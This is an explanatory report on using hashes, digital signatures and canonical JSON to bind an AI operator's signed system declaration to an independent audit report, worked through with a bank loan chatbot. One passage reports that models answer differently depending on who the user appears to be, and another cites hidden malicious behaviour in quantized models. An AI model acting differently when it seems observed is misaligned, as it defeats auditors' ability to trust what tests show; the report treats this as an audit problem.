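# Linking operators' signed declarations to independent audit reports for deployed AI systems

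## The two documents, the people who rely on them, and the cryptography they use

An organisation that runs an AI system can publish a description that states which model the system uses, which instructions and filters surround the model, and what the organisation claims about the system's accuracy or safety. An outside organisation can examine the system and publish a report of what it found. Anyone using the two documents to decide whether to trust the system needs to know whether they belong together and whether someone has altered either of them since publication. Cryptography makes both easy to check. The first organisation signs its description, and the second includes a short fingerprint of that exact description in its own report and signs the report. Any third party can then recompute the fingerprint from the description and compare it with the one in the report.

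The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it (some laws say provider or deployer). It signs a declaration, which is a machine-readable description of the system that includes the operator's claims about it. The auditor, an organisation independent of the operator, examines the system and signs an audit report, which contains the findings and identifies the declaration they concern. A relying party is anyone who checks the documents before trusting the system, such as a customer, regulator, insurer or journalist.

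The method comes from software distribution, where a product passes through many suppliers between programmer and user. Suppliers attach signed records to it, such as lists of components (software bills of materials), test results and release approvals. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), now an Internet standards document, sets out a general design for publishing such records. The threats it lists include falsified test results. A signed statement can come from the product's maker or from an independent third party such as an auditor, so a declaration and an audit report can both be published this way. *AIBoMGen* (2026) applies these records to machine learning. Its prototype platform trains a model, produces a signed list of what went into it, and lets a verifier upload a model or dataset file to check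 it against the recorded fingerprint.

By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can show to be more or less likely. They recommended work on third-party auditing, audit trails and secure hardware, and noted that the field had no established best practices for auditing AI. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

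### What each party knows and wants

The operator knows the most about the system, because its staff can see which model version is live, the hidden instructions and the incident reports. It wants to keep much of this private, often for good reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. An audit can help the operator win customers by reassuring business and government buyers without exposing those details, and it may serve as evidence in court. But according to Brundage and colleagues, developers who grant outsiders private access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

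Their paper covers companies that build the most capable models and expressly leaves out those that only deploy a model built by someone else. Many operators are in the second group. It adds that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. Such an operator is therefore also a relying party in relation to its own supplier.

The auditor sees only some of the private material, and only for a limited time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors most need access to people. Auditors also keep their test questions secret, since an operator who knows them can prepare for them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) treats mutual distrust as the normal case: the model's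 provider will not hand over the model, the auditor will show its tests only to regulators, and the audit runs on rented machines that neither controls. An auditor with a reputation to protect also has an interest in preventing its report from being presented alongside a system it never examined.

The relying party knows little beyond what the operator and the auditor choose to publish. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. Relying parties have different needs. A customer cares about the service as it runs today, while a regulator investigating an accident may need the declaration that was in force on a particular day last year, which the operator may have replaced several times since.

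### What goes wrong with two unlinked files

Suppose the operator posts a system description and an audit report on its website as ordinary PDF files, and the report identifies the system by product name and month.

The operator can edit the description after the audit, for example by deleting a limitation or raising an accuracy figure. The report still refers to "the description supplied by the operator", so a reader cannot tell which version the auditor saw. The file's date is unreliable because whoever controls the server can set it.

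The operator can also show a report on one version of the system as if it covered another. This can happen through ordinary human error, and Schnabl and colleagues give mixed-up audit results and the accidental deployment of a wrong model version as examples. Reports can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they ask for "living assessments, not stale PDFs". Signing each file separately does not prevent this problem, because both signatures would be valid even if the two documents described different versions of the system.

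Forgery is even easier, because anyone with a PDF editor can copy an auditor's logo onto an invented report or delete the paragraph stating the auditor's reservations from a genuine one.

Finally, someone can withhold an unfavourable report. An operator might commission three audits and publish only the most favourable, or rely on a contract that forbids the auditor to publish. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 to give embedded outside evaluators the right to publish their findings. The company would keep a right to redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Unlike the other failures, withholding cannot be detected by examining the published files.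 The remedy has to be a duty to register every report publicly, for instance in a transparency log, an append-only record that lets others detect whether its keeper has altered or hidden entries.

### Hash functions

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length output called the digest, according to the *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* from NIST, the US standards institute. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces a 256-bit digest. The digest of a declaration D is h_D = H(D), where H is the hash function. H uses no secret, so anyone who has D can compute the same h_D. Changing one comma in D changes about half the bits of h_D.

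There are only 2^256 possible digests and far more possible documents, so different documents with the same digest certainly exist. What matters is that nobody can find them, and there are several versions of "find":

- Preimage resistance: given only a digest h, nobody can feasibly produce a document that hashes to h. An operator can therefore publish the digest of a confidential file without giving the file away, provided the contents are not so predictable that an outsider could hash every plausible guess.
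- Second-preimage resistance: given a document D, nobody can feasibly produce a different D′ with H(D′) = H(D). This is what defeats editing after the audit.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly produce any two different documents with the same digest, even when free to choose both.

Collision resistance matters because the operator writes the declaration. Without it, a dishonest operator could prepare two declarations with the same digest, one making modest claims and the other making inflated ones. The operator could then give the auditor the modest declaration and publish the inflated one once the report is out, and the digest in the report would match.

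Collisions also take the least computation to find of the three. Each attempt to match a given 256-bit digest succeeds with probability 2^-256, so an attacker needs about 2^256 attempts. An attacker who wants any collision can compare every document with every other. Among n documents there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, roughly n²/2, and each pair matches with probability 2^-256, so the expected number of matches is about n²/2^257. This number reaches one half when n = 2^128, which cryptographers call the birthday bound. An attacker could in principle produce that many versions of a text by choosing between two harmless wordings in each of 128 places. Computing their digests would take about eleven billion years at 10^21 digests a second.

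NIST's *Hash Functions* lists the same figures as security strengths for SHA-256: 128 bits against collisions and 256 bits against preimages. Its strength against second preimages falls slightly as documents get longer. It is 256 bits minus log2 of the number of 512-bit blocks, which leaves 242 bits for a one-mebibyte file. The older SHA-1 has a collision strength below 80 bits, which is too low. In 2017 a team from the Dutch institute CWI and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest.

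A digest doesn't show how much a document changed or whether the change mattered. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), for example, describes a scheme for auditing AI software without disclosing it. The scheme ties each proof to a digest of the audited files, so any recompilation, recalibration or parameter update invalidates all earlier proofs. Similarly, if an operator edits a declaration, the old report no longer matches it, whether the edit corrects a spelling mistake or deletes a warning.

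The same structured data, such as a list of named fields, can be written as many different byte sequences, for example with the fields in another order or with extra spaces, and these sequences have different digests. The signer and the checker therefore both convert the data to its canonical form, the single byte sequence that an agreed set of rules assigns to it, before computing the digest.

### Digital signatures

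Because anyone can compute a digest, a forger can write a fake audit report that contains the correct h_D. Something has to tie the report to the auditor, and a digital signature does this. A signature scheme consists of three procedures:

- KeyGen() → (sk, pk). The signer generates a private key sk, which stays secret, and a matching public key pk, which anyone may have.
- Sign(sk, m) → σ. The signer computes a signature σ from the private key and the document m.
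- Verify(pk, m, σ) → valid or invalid. Anyone with the public key can run this check.

A signature scheme counts as secure if an attacker who has obtained signatures on many documents of their choice still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. A forger can scan a handwritten signature and paste it under another text, but σ depends on every bit of m and fails on any other document. In practice, most schemes hash m first and sign the digest, so a signature on one document would also be valid for another with the same digest (a hash collision). Digital signatures are in routine use. A web browser, for example, uses them to check that it has reached an authentic site (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

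In the basic scheme, the operator signs D. The auditor writes a report A that contains h_D, and signs A. The relying party verifies both signatures, recomputes H(D), and compares the result with the value in A. An edited declaration, or a declaration of another version, gives a different digest. A forged or altered report fails signature verification, as long as the relying party has the auditor's real public key and nobody has stolen the private key.

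Signature schemes can weaken over time, which matters for documents that someone may want to check in court ten years later. A large quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures now in general use. NIST's main replacement, ML-DSA, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than anyone had expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than older attacks, which are already far from practical. The group is still concerned about the trend because it expects improvements soon. An earlier attack found by AI did more concrete damage, but to HAWK,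 a candidate scheme with no production use. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the loss for HAWK-512 at 20 bits or more from a target of 128. Aumasson does not expect language models to break symmetric cryptography, which is usually taken to include hash functions, so the signatures seem more likely to need replacing than the hashes.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a US deadline of 2031 for moving high-value systems to quantum-resistant signatures. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes official advice that being able to replace an algorithm is no less important than the algorithm's strength. The practical consequences for declarations and audit reports are modest. Their format should name the algorithms it uses and leave room for others. It should also allow two signatures from mathematically unrelated schemes on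 the same document, a combination the Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages.

### Four separate questions

A relying party who has run all the checks above may feel entitled to trust the system. There are really four questions, though, and it is easy to let a good answer to one stand in for another:

1. Are the documents intact?
2. Who signed them?
3. Are the claims in them true?
4. Is the system they describe the one now running?

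Hashing and signing answer only the first two questions, and the answer to the second can be less informative than it looks. In the *AIBoMGen* prototype, the platform signs everything with a single key pair, so a valid signature identifies the platform, not the engineer who submitted the job.

Cryptography alone cannot show that a declaration is true, because an operator can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Birkholz and colleagues say that their design does not prevent dishonest issuers but makes them accountable, because an issuer cannot later disown a signed statement or delete it unnoticed. The evidence for the claims has to come from the auditor's work, and audits vary greatly in how much assurance they provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the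 highest level could an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company.

Properties of the AI systems themselves make auditing harder. In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko notes that the effects were small on average, but that answers to supposed AI-lab employees tended to be more cautious. A test session may therefore not show how a system responds to other users. Auditors also can't verify a trained model by rebuilding it, as an independent party can with ordinary software by recompiling the source code and comparing digests. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) attributes this in part to driver and system versions, which alter the numerical results of training.

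h_D fixes only the text of the declaration, so it can't answer the last question, which is about a machine. Even if the declaration lists the digest of every model file, the operator might be serving something else, deliberately or by mistake. A customer who uses the system over the internet sees only its replies and can't hash its files. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of which software a machine has loaded, can partly solve this problem, but only if the declaration describes the system precisely enough to determine whether the machine is running the same one.

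## Describing and fingerprinting the deployed system

Suppose a bank is the operator of a chatbot that answers customers' questions about its personal loans. The bank downloaded an openly available language model and runs it on its own servers. Its staff have added instructions, a few software tools, a store of loan documents and some filters. The bank's declaration has to describe all this precisely enough that an auditor and a customer can tell whether they are looking at the same system.

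A model's name does not identify the deployed system precisely enough. In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, a guide for users of its model catalogue, one model name can cover several profiles, and each profile downloads its files from a particular version tag. The guide's example tag is "bf16-tool-calling-fix". Presumably an earlier version under the same name handled tool calls badly, and a declaration that gave only the name would fit both versions.

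### What the declaration has to name

A declaration needs to cover at least the following:

- Model weights: the numbers that training produced, often many gigabytes of them. A quantized copy, which stores the numbers at lower precision to save memory, is a different set of weights and can behave differently.
- Tokenizer: the table and rules that split text into the units the model processes.
- Inference settings: for example the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word, and the maximum length of an answer.
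- System prompt: the hidden instructions that the model receives before the customer's question.
- Tools and permissions: the software functions the model can call, and what each may do. Reading a customer's loan balance is much less risky than changing a repayment date.
- Retrieval data: documents that the system searches and adds to the prompt before answering. For the chatbot these are rate tables and loan terms.
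- Filters: separate programs that block or rewrite questions and answers.
- Intended use: who may use the system and for what, and which uses the operator excludes.
- Version and dates: which release this is and from when the declaration applies.

An attacker can also tamper with many of these parts. In *AI Supply Chain Integrity*, Hemingway (2026) lists retrieval data, tool definitions and prompt templates alongside the model, and warns that a compromised component can produce outputs that look normal.

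An AI bill of materials already covers part of this list. It is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, such as its datasets, licences and documentation, usually in one of two standard formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Software can generate one. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) describes an SPDX generator that combines fixed rules with a language model, so an operator would want to check its output before signing it.

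In practice these inventories are incomplete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated them for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on the hosting site Hugging Face, and scored how many of the expected fields were filled in. The mean score was 54.31 out of 100 and the best was 68.70. About 73% of the inventories named a licence and 39% a dataset. The fields for model documentation, which include limitations and ethical considerations, were 19.51% complete on average. The score measures only whether a field is present, so a wrong entry counts as much as a correct one.

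A more basic problem is that these inventories describe a model as its developer published it. Nothing on Hugging Face could reveal the bank's system prompt or what its tools are allowed to do. *AIBoMGen* also notes that tools like ALOHA, which generate the inventory afterwards from published metadata, can't detect tampering or a substituted dataset because they never observe the training.

Other proposals come closer to what an operator would sign. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) lists fields in ten categories and includes the tools that monitor a model after deployment. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "risk manifest" with fields for purpose, prohibited uses, monitoring and limitations. Its sample manifest, for a hospital triage tool, includes the limitation "not validated for pediatric patients".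 The bank needs entries like this because an accuracy figure for loan questions doesn't measure how well the chatbot handles questions about mortgages.

### Which parts the operator can fingerprint

The weights, tokenizer, system prompt, tool definitions and filter rules are files, so the bank can hash them exactly. If it wants to keep the prompt secret, it can publish a salted digest, which is made by hashing the prompt together with secret random data so that outsiders cannot test guesses. Inference settings are a few numbers, so it is simpler to print them in the declaration than to hash them.

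The loan documents are harder to fingerprint because they change whenever the bank changes a rate, possibly every day. A digest of today's documents could be out of date tomorrow. The bank can instead declare where the documents come from and who approves them, and record a digest of each night's snapshot. An investigator could then establish which rate table the chatbot was using on a given day. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) takes a similar approach to training data. It argues that embedding raw datasets in a bill of materials is often neither feasible nor desirable, and instead uses references, descriptions of how the data was transformed, and cryptographic links.

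The bank cannot inspect some parts of the system at all. It downloaded the model, so it knows only what the developer disclosed about the training data. If one of its tools calls a credit-scoring service at another company, the bank can hash the tool's definition but not the software that answers the call. For such parts, the declaration can only repeat what the supplier has stated or signed, and should label it as the supplier's statement.

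### Hashing the weights

A large model usually arrives as a directory of files. The two traditional methods are to sign the directory as a single block or to sign each file separately, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes both as a poor fit for models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says that with separate signatures the files can get out of sync and the user has to fetch and check many signatures. The group recommends a single signed manifest listing every file with its digest.

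For files f_1, …, f_n with names p_1, …, p_n, the signer computes a digest d_i = H(f_i) of each file, puts the list of pairs (p_i, d_i) into canonical form, and hashes the list to get a single root digest, h_W. The list has to include the names because otherwise someone could swap the contents of two files without changing the set of digests. To check a copy, a user verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk, and compares every digest with the list. A user who needs only some of the files, for instance because the directory holds the same model in two formats, can check just those.

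Individual files can still be very large, and SHA-256 has to process a file from beginning to end. The remedy is to cut the data into chunks and hash many chunks at once. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, do this in a system called AFTUNE, which records how a cloud provider fine-tunes and runs a model. AFTUNE processes each array of numbers X in three steps:

1. Flatten X into one long row and cut it into m chunks of fixed size. For the two language models in the experiments, a chunk held 3,072 or 4,096 numbers.
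2. Compute h_k = H(chunk_k) for all the chunks in parallel on the graphics processor (GPU).
3. Join the chunk digests in order and hash the result: root = H(h_0 ‖ h_1 ‖ … ‖ h_{m−1}), where ‖ means "followed by".

Chunking does not weaken the fingerprint, because finding two different arrays with the same root would break the collision resistance of H. If the arrays have different lists of chunk digests, those lists are a collision in H. If the lists are the same, two different chunks must have the same digest, which is also a collision.

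However, the root depends on how it is computed. It differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the same data, and changing the chunk size changes the root. A declaration therefore has to state the hash function, the chunk size and the order of the chunks, or an honest checker will get a mismatch on an unchanged file.

Jin and colleagues found that their system, AFTUNE, made fine-tuning take 11% to 28% longer on the model Qwen3-14B and 18% to 36% longer on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on how finely it divided the run. Answering a request took 4% to 15% longer on the same two models. The extra time comes from recording whole runs: AFTUNE repeatedly hashes and stores intermediate results so that a customer can audit them later. The bank needs to hash its weights only once per release, which takes far less computation.

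*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) gives a hashing time closer to the bank's. It reports that GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. If that model uses four bytes per parameter, the rate is about a quarter of a gigabyte per second, and a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter (140 gigabytes) would take nearly ten minutes. That would be acceptable once per release, but the Coalition for Secure AI advises checking a model immediately before loading it as well as after download, and such a delay at every restart would tempt engineers to switch the check off.

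Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes the model on the GPU as it loads. It splits the weights into 8,192-byte blocks and hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes neighbouring digests in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. Their fastest design was usually between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The gains were largest for hash functions that CPUs have no special instructions for. With SHA-256, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all their designs.

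A tree also reduces the computation needed to re-sign a model after a small update. The 140-gigabyte model has about 17 million blocks, but if one changes, the signer needs to recompute only the digests between that block and the root, which number about 25. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes using this to re-sign models that developers update incrementally. Gan and Ghodsi's method can also output a digest for every layer of the network, which lets an auditor confirm that fine-tuning altered only the layers the operator said it would.

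### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

Publishers of models have begun to sign such manifests routinely. The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that can cover weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets together. The file is separate from the model, so nobody has to repackage the model to sign it. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, explained in an episode of OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that signing is needed because nobody can tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights. Several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, and only one of them belongs to Meta, which makes Llama.

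Adoption of model signing is growing, though from a small base. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Maruseac said the model-sharing site Kaggle generates a signature when a user uploads a model, then verifies the signature on its own servers. The working group's report, *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), also lists IBM and Cohere as adopters.

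A valid signature may cover less than a user expects. The documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* library shows how to leave files out of the manifest. Its example omits a README and version-control data, which is harmless. But a careless publisher could also omit a configuration file, and the signature would still verify after someone had changed that file. The checker should therefore read the list of files in the manifest and refuse to load anything that isn't on it.

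Version 1.0 of the library came out in April 2025 and version 1.1 that autumn. In July 2026 Maruseac described plans for version 2, which would gather all the signed claims about a model into one file. A claim might be a test score or a statement that model B is a quantized copy of model A. One proposal gives each claim its own line, and Maruseac acknowledged that somebody could delete a line. A publisher could remove a poor test result that way, much as an operator can withhold an unfavourable audit report. A developer, ralphbean, has asked whether the model's own signature should include digests of the other claims, which would require the publisher to sign the model again after every new test.

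The working group also wants to sign datasets and the instruction files that AI agents use. Maruseac expects this to need almost no new code, because the library treats a model as a directory of files. So the bank could put its system prompt, tool definitions and filter rules in a directory and fingerprint them with the same software.

### When the operator rents the model

Many operators never hold the model's weights. They send text to another company's interface, get text back, and know only the model's name and perhaps a version date. If the bank worked this way, it could still hash its own prompt, tools and filters, but it would have no h_W to declare. The supplier could switch to a quantized copy, add its own hidden instructions, or send some requests to a smaller model to save money. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) lists this last practice, "silent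 substitution", among the threats to customers.

Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal with no official standing, and its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026. It is still useful as an account of what a supplier would have to sign. It defines a chain of records in which each contains the digest of the one before:

1. A training-data record, with one root digest for all the documents in the training set.
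2. A weights record, with the model's identifier and the digest of its weights.
3. A quantization record, if the supplier compresses the model, which ties the compressed file to the original and gives the error introduced in each layer. Sharif cites research in which attackers hid malicious behaviour in quantized models with a success rate of 88.7%.
4. A deployment record, which ties a signing key to the weights loaded at one particular service.
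5. A signature on every answer, covering digests of the question, the answer and the weights, together with the time and a sequence number.

The last of these would let the bank store each conversation with a signed statement of which weights produced it. No production system signed individual answers when Sharif wrote the draft in March 2026.

A supplier can publish a digest of its model's weights and still keep the weights secret. Jin and colleagues also assume that the supplier publishes a digest of its base model. They want it to do so before signing any customer contract, because it can't yet tailor a tampered model to a particular customer.

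The scheme has two gaps. First, a dishonest supplier could run a small model and sign its answers with the digest of the large one. Remote attestation would make this harder, and Sharif's deployment record has a field for it. Second, the record has no field for the supplier's own hidden instructions, filters or sampling settings, so the supplier could change all of these and every signature would still verify. To meet the bank's needs, the supplier would have to add digests or values for them and sign a new record whenever they changed.

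Without any of this, the bank can only record the supplier, the model name, the most specific version label available and the dates of use, all marked as the supplier's statement. It should choose a dated version over a label such as "latest", which makes it easy for the supplier to substitute another model. The audit report could then cover the bank's own prompt, tools and filters, and the behaviour of the whole system during the test period. Its findings about the model itself would lapse unnoticed when the supplier changed the model.

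### How much one digest should cover

If a single digest covers the whole deployed system, even fixing a typo in the system prompt breaks the match with the audit report. After a month of such mismatches, people will stop paying attention to them, including mismatches caused by important changes.

A digest of the weights alone has the opposite fault. Suppose someone deletes the sentence "If the customer mentions missed payments, offer a human adviser" from the prompt. The digest stays the same, so the report still appears to apply, but the chatbot now treats customers in difficulty quite differently.

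The bank can deal with this in several ways, which work best together. The simplest is to give each part its own digest and sort the parts into tiers. Any edit still changes the digest of the whole declaration, but if only the prompt changed, a reader can see at once that the weights, tools and filters are the ones the auditor examined. If the prompt includes changing values such as today's date, the bank can hash a template with blanks for those values and declare what may go in each blank.

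For numerical settings, the bank can declare an allowed range, such as a temperature between 0 and 0.3. Ranges save paperwork but give the auditor more to test, since the findings have to hold across the whole range. With ten settings, testing every combination of just the highest and lowest values means 2^10 = 1,024 configurations. A bank that declares wide ranges will probably get an audit that tested only a few points inside them.

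A change is material if the old findings may no longer hold after it. Laws have their own tests for this. Technically, the size of an edit is a bad guide, because deleting the word "not" from a prompt can reverse an instruction, while rewriting three paragraphs may change nothing. A better rule would depend on which part changed and on the results of repeating the tests. New weights or a new tool permission would require a new audit. A new prompt would require rerunning a fixed set of tests, and a new audit only if a result fell below the declared figure. The auditor should run these tests so that the questions stay secret.

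An operator that waits until after each edit to decide whether it was material will be inclined to say it wasn't. The bank should therefore write the rule for which edits are material into the declaration before the audit, so that the auditor can object to it and any later change to the rule changes the digest.

### The chatbot's declaration

Here is a short declaration for the bank's chatbot. Symbols such as h_W stand for the actual digests.

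```json
{
  "operator": "Example Bank",
  "system": "loan-advice-chatbot",
  "version": "4.2",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-02",
  "intended_use": "Questions from adult customers about personal loans",
  "excluded_use": ["credit decisions", "debt counselling"],
  "hash_method": "SHA-256; weights as a manifest with one digest per file",
  "fixed": {
    "weights": "h_W",
    "tokenizer": "h_T",
    "tools": "h_U",
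    "filters": "h_F"
  },
  "retest": { "prompt_template": "h_P" },
  "ranges": {
    "temperature": [0, 0.3],
    "max_answer_tokens": [200, 800]
  },
  "daily": {
    "loan_documents": "Approved by product team; digest logged nightly"
  },
  "change_rules": {
    "fixed": "New declaration and new audit",
    "retest": "New declaration; auditor repeats tests for claims 1 and 3",
    "ranges": "No action inside the range",
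    "daily": "No action while source and approval stay the same"
  },
  "claims": [
    { "id": 1, "text": "Gives the correct interest rate in at least 99% of test questions" },
    { "id": 2, "text": "Cannot approve, refuse or alter a loan" },
    { "id": 3, "text": "Offers a human adviser in at least 98% of test conversations that mention missed payments" }
  ]
}
```

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about a model's digest, claims about how it was produced, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. The bank's declaration lists digest claims under "fixed" and "retest" and property claims under "claims". It has no claims about how the model was produced because the bank did not train it. The numbers let an auditor identify unambiguously which claims they confirm and which they reject.

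The claims also depend on different parts of the system. An auditor can check claim 2 without statistics, by reading the tool definitions behind h_U and the permissions they grant. Claim 3 depends heavily on the prompt, so a new prompt triggers a retest. Claim 1 depends on the loan documents, and the right answers to its test questions change whenever the bank changes a rate, so the auditor has to update the answer key before each run.

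If the bank rented its model, it would replace the entries for the weights and the tokenizer with the supplier's name, the model name and the version label, and mark them as the supplier's statement. Since the bank could not detect every change to the model, it would also have to move the model out of the "fixed" tier and schedule regular retests.

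## Turning a document into bytes that everyone hashes alike

Suppose the bank's auditor loads the chatbot's declaration into a database and exports it a month later. The export program lists the fields in another order and writes 0.3 as 0.30. Nothing about the chatbot has changed, but the digest no longer matches. Here is the problem in two lines of JSON, the text format of the declaration:

```
{"temperature": [0, 0.3], "max_answer_tokens": [200, 800]}
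{"max_answer_tokens":[200,800],"temperature":[0.0,0.30]}
```

A program reads the same settings from either line, but their digests are unrelated.

Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, gives the condition a format must meet to avoid this. Let enc be the function that writes an object x as bytes, and dec the function that reads bytes back. The format is canonical if enc(x) is the only byte sequence that dec reads as x, that is, if dec⁻¹({x}) = {enc(x)}. A program that always writes one half as "1/2" still fails the condition if its reader also accepts "2/4". The condition also fails if one byte sequence can stand for two different objects. Brömme notes that engineers working on Bitcoin, Cosmos, zero-knowledge circuits and software supply chains each discovered such failures independently and gave them different names.

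One remedy is to convert every document to its canonical form before hashing it. The other is to keep the exact bytes that the signer hashed, without ever re-serializing the document.

### The JSON Canonicalization Scheme

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set out the best-known rules for JSON. Their document is number 8785 in the RFC series, which also contains the Internet standards, but it has only informational status. It borrows heavily from ECMAScript, the formal name for JavaScript, because browsers already contain the necessary code. Rundgren and colleagues give these rules:

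1. Input: no object may use the same key twice, every string must be valid Unicode, and every number must fit the 64-bit floating-point format known as a double.
2. Whitespace: remove all of it, except inside strings.
3. Strings: write each character as itself, apart from quotation marks, backslashes and control characters. Five common control characters have short codes, such as \n for a new line. The rest take the form \u000f, with lower-case letters.
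4. Numbers: print them as ECMAScript does, which is roughly the shortest decimal that reads back as the same double. Very large and very small numbers get an exponent, starting at 1e+21 on the large side. Minus zero becomes 0.
5. Keys: sort the keys of every object, including objects inside other objects, by their UTF-16 code units (the 16-bit numbers that JavaScript uses to store text). Leave lists in their original order.
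6. Output: encode the result in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web.

The RFC applies them to a small sample object, whose three keys are "numbers", "string" and "literals", in that order. The main changes are these:

| In the sample | In canonical form | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "numbers" is the first key | "literals" is the first key | Keys go in alphabetical order |
| `333333333.33333329` | `333333333.3333333` | Both spellings denote the same double |
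| `4.50` | `4.5` | The final zero adds nothing |
| `1E30` | `1e+30` | ECMAScript writes large exponents this way |
| `2e-3` | `0.002` | The number is not small enough for an exponent |
| `\u20ac` | `€` | Ordinary characters stand for themselves |
| `\u000F` | `\u000f` | Control characters keep their code, in lower case |
| `\u000a` | `\n` | A new line has a short code |

The spaces and line breaks between the items disappear, and the list under "literals" keeps its order. The result is a single line of 118 bytes that starts with 7b 22 6c, the codes for a brace, a quotation mark and the letter l. The euro sign takes three bytes, e2 82 ac.

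Here is a fragment of the bank's declaration, as an export program might write it, followed by its canonical form:

```
{
  "version": "4.2",
  "excluded_use": ["credit decisions", "debt counselling"],
  "ranges": { "temperature": [0, 0.30], "max_answer_tokens": [200, 800] }
}
```

```
{"excluded_use":["credit decisions","debt counselling"],"ranges":
{"max_answer_tokens":[200,800],"temperature":[0,0.3]},"version":"4.2"}
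```

JCS leaves the two excluded uses in their original order because it preserves the order of every list, even when that order has no meaning, as here. Swapping the two would change the digest, so the declaration format should prescribe an order for such lists.

The quotation marks around the version matter too. Without them, the version would be a number, JCS would shorten 4.20 to 4.2, and releases 4.2 and 4.20 would have the same canonical form.

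### Where canonical JSON goes wrong

Long integers cause a similar collision. A double can hold every whole number up to 2^53, but just above that only every second one. Suppose the declaration records a random seed, a number that fixes the chatbot's otherwise random choice of words. Seeds of 2^53 and 2^53 + 1 would produce the same canonical form, although the chatbot might answer differently with each. A program written in Python, which keeps long integers exact, might print all the digits and produce a different digest. Rundgren and colleagues require applications to write such numbers as strings.

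Strings are safe only if software doesn't change them. Some parsers, the programs that turn text into data, recognise dates and convert them as they read. In the RFC's example, the time "2019-01-28T07:45:10Z" becomes "2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z", and the string "055" becomes "55". The same could happen to the bank's "valid_from" date, so a program should canonicalise the original string before interpreting it as a date.

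Unicode can represent many accented letters in two ways. The é in "crédit" can be one character, or a plain e followed by a separate accent. JCS deliberately preserves the difference. If a bank types the name of a loan in one form and a text editor saves it in the other, the digests will differ even though the two files look identical on screen.

Sorting can also fail in a more obscure way. The RFC's test data includes a grinning-face emoji and a Hebrew letter as keys. The emoji's Unicode code point is 128,512 and the letter's is 64,307, so a library that sorts by code point puts the letter first. JCS sorts by UTF-16 units instead. UTF-16 stores the emoji as two units, the first of which is 55,357, so JCS puts the emoji first. Keys with anything other than plain English characters (ASCII) are rare, so this bug may go unnoticed for years. The bank can avoid it by using only ASCII keys. Nora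 Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* lists sort order among four recurring bugs in implementations. The other three involve when numbers switch to exponents, half-characters left over from a split emoji, and the handling of minus zero and "not a number".

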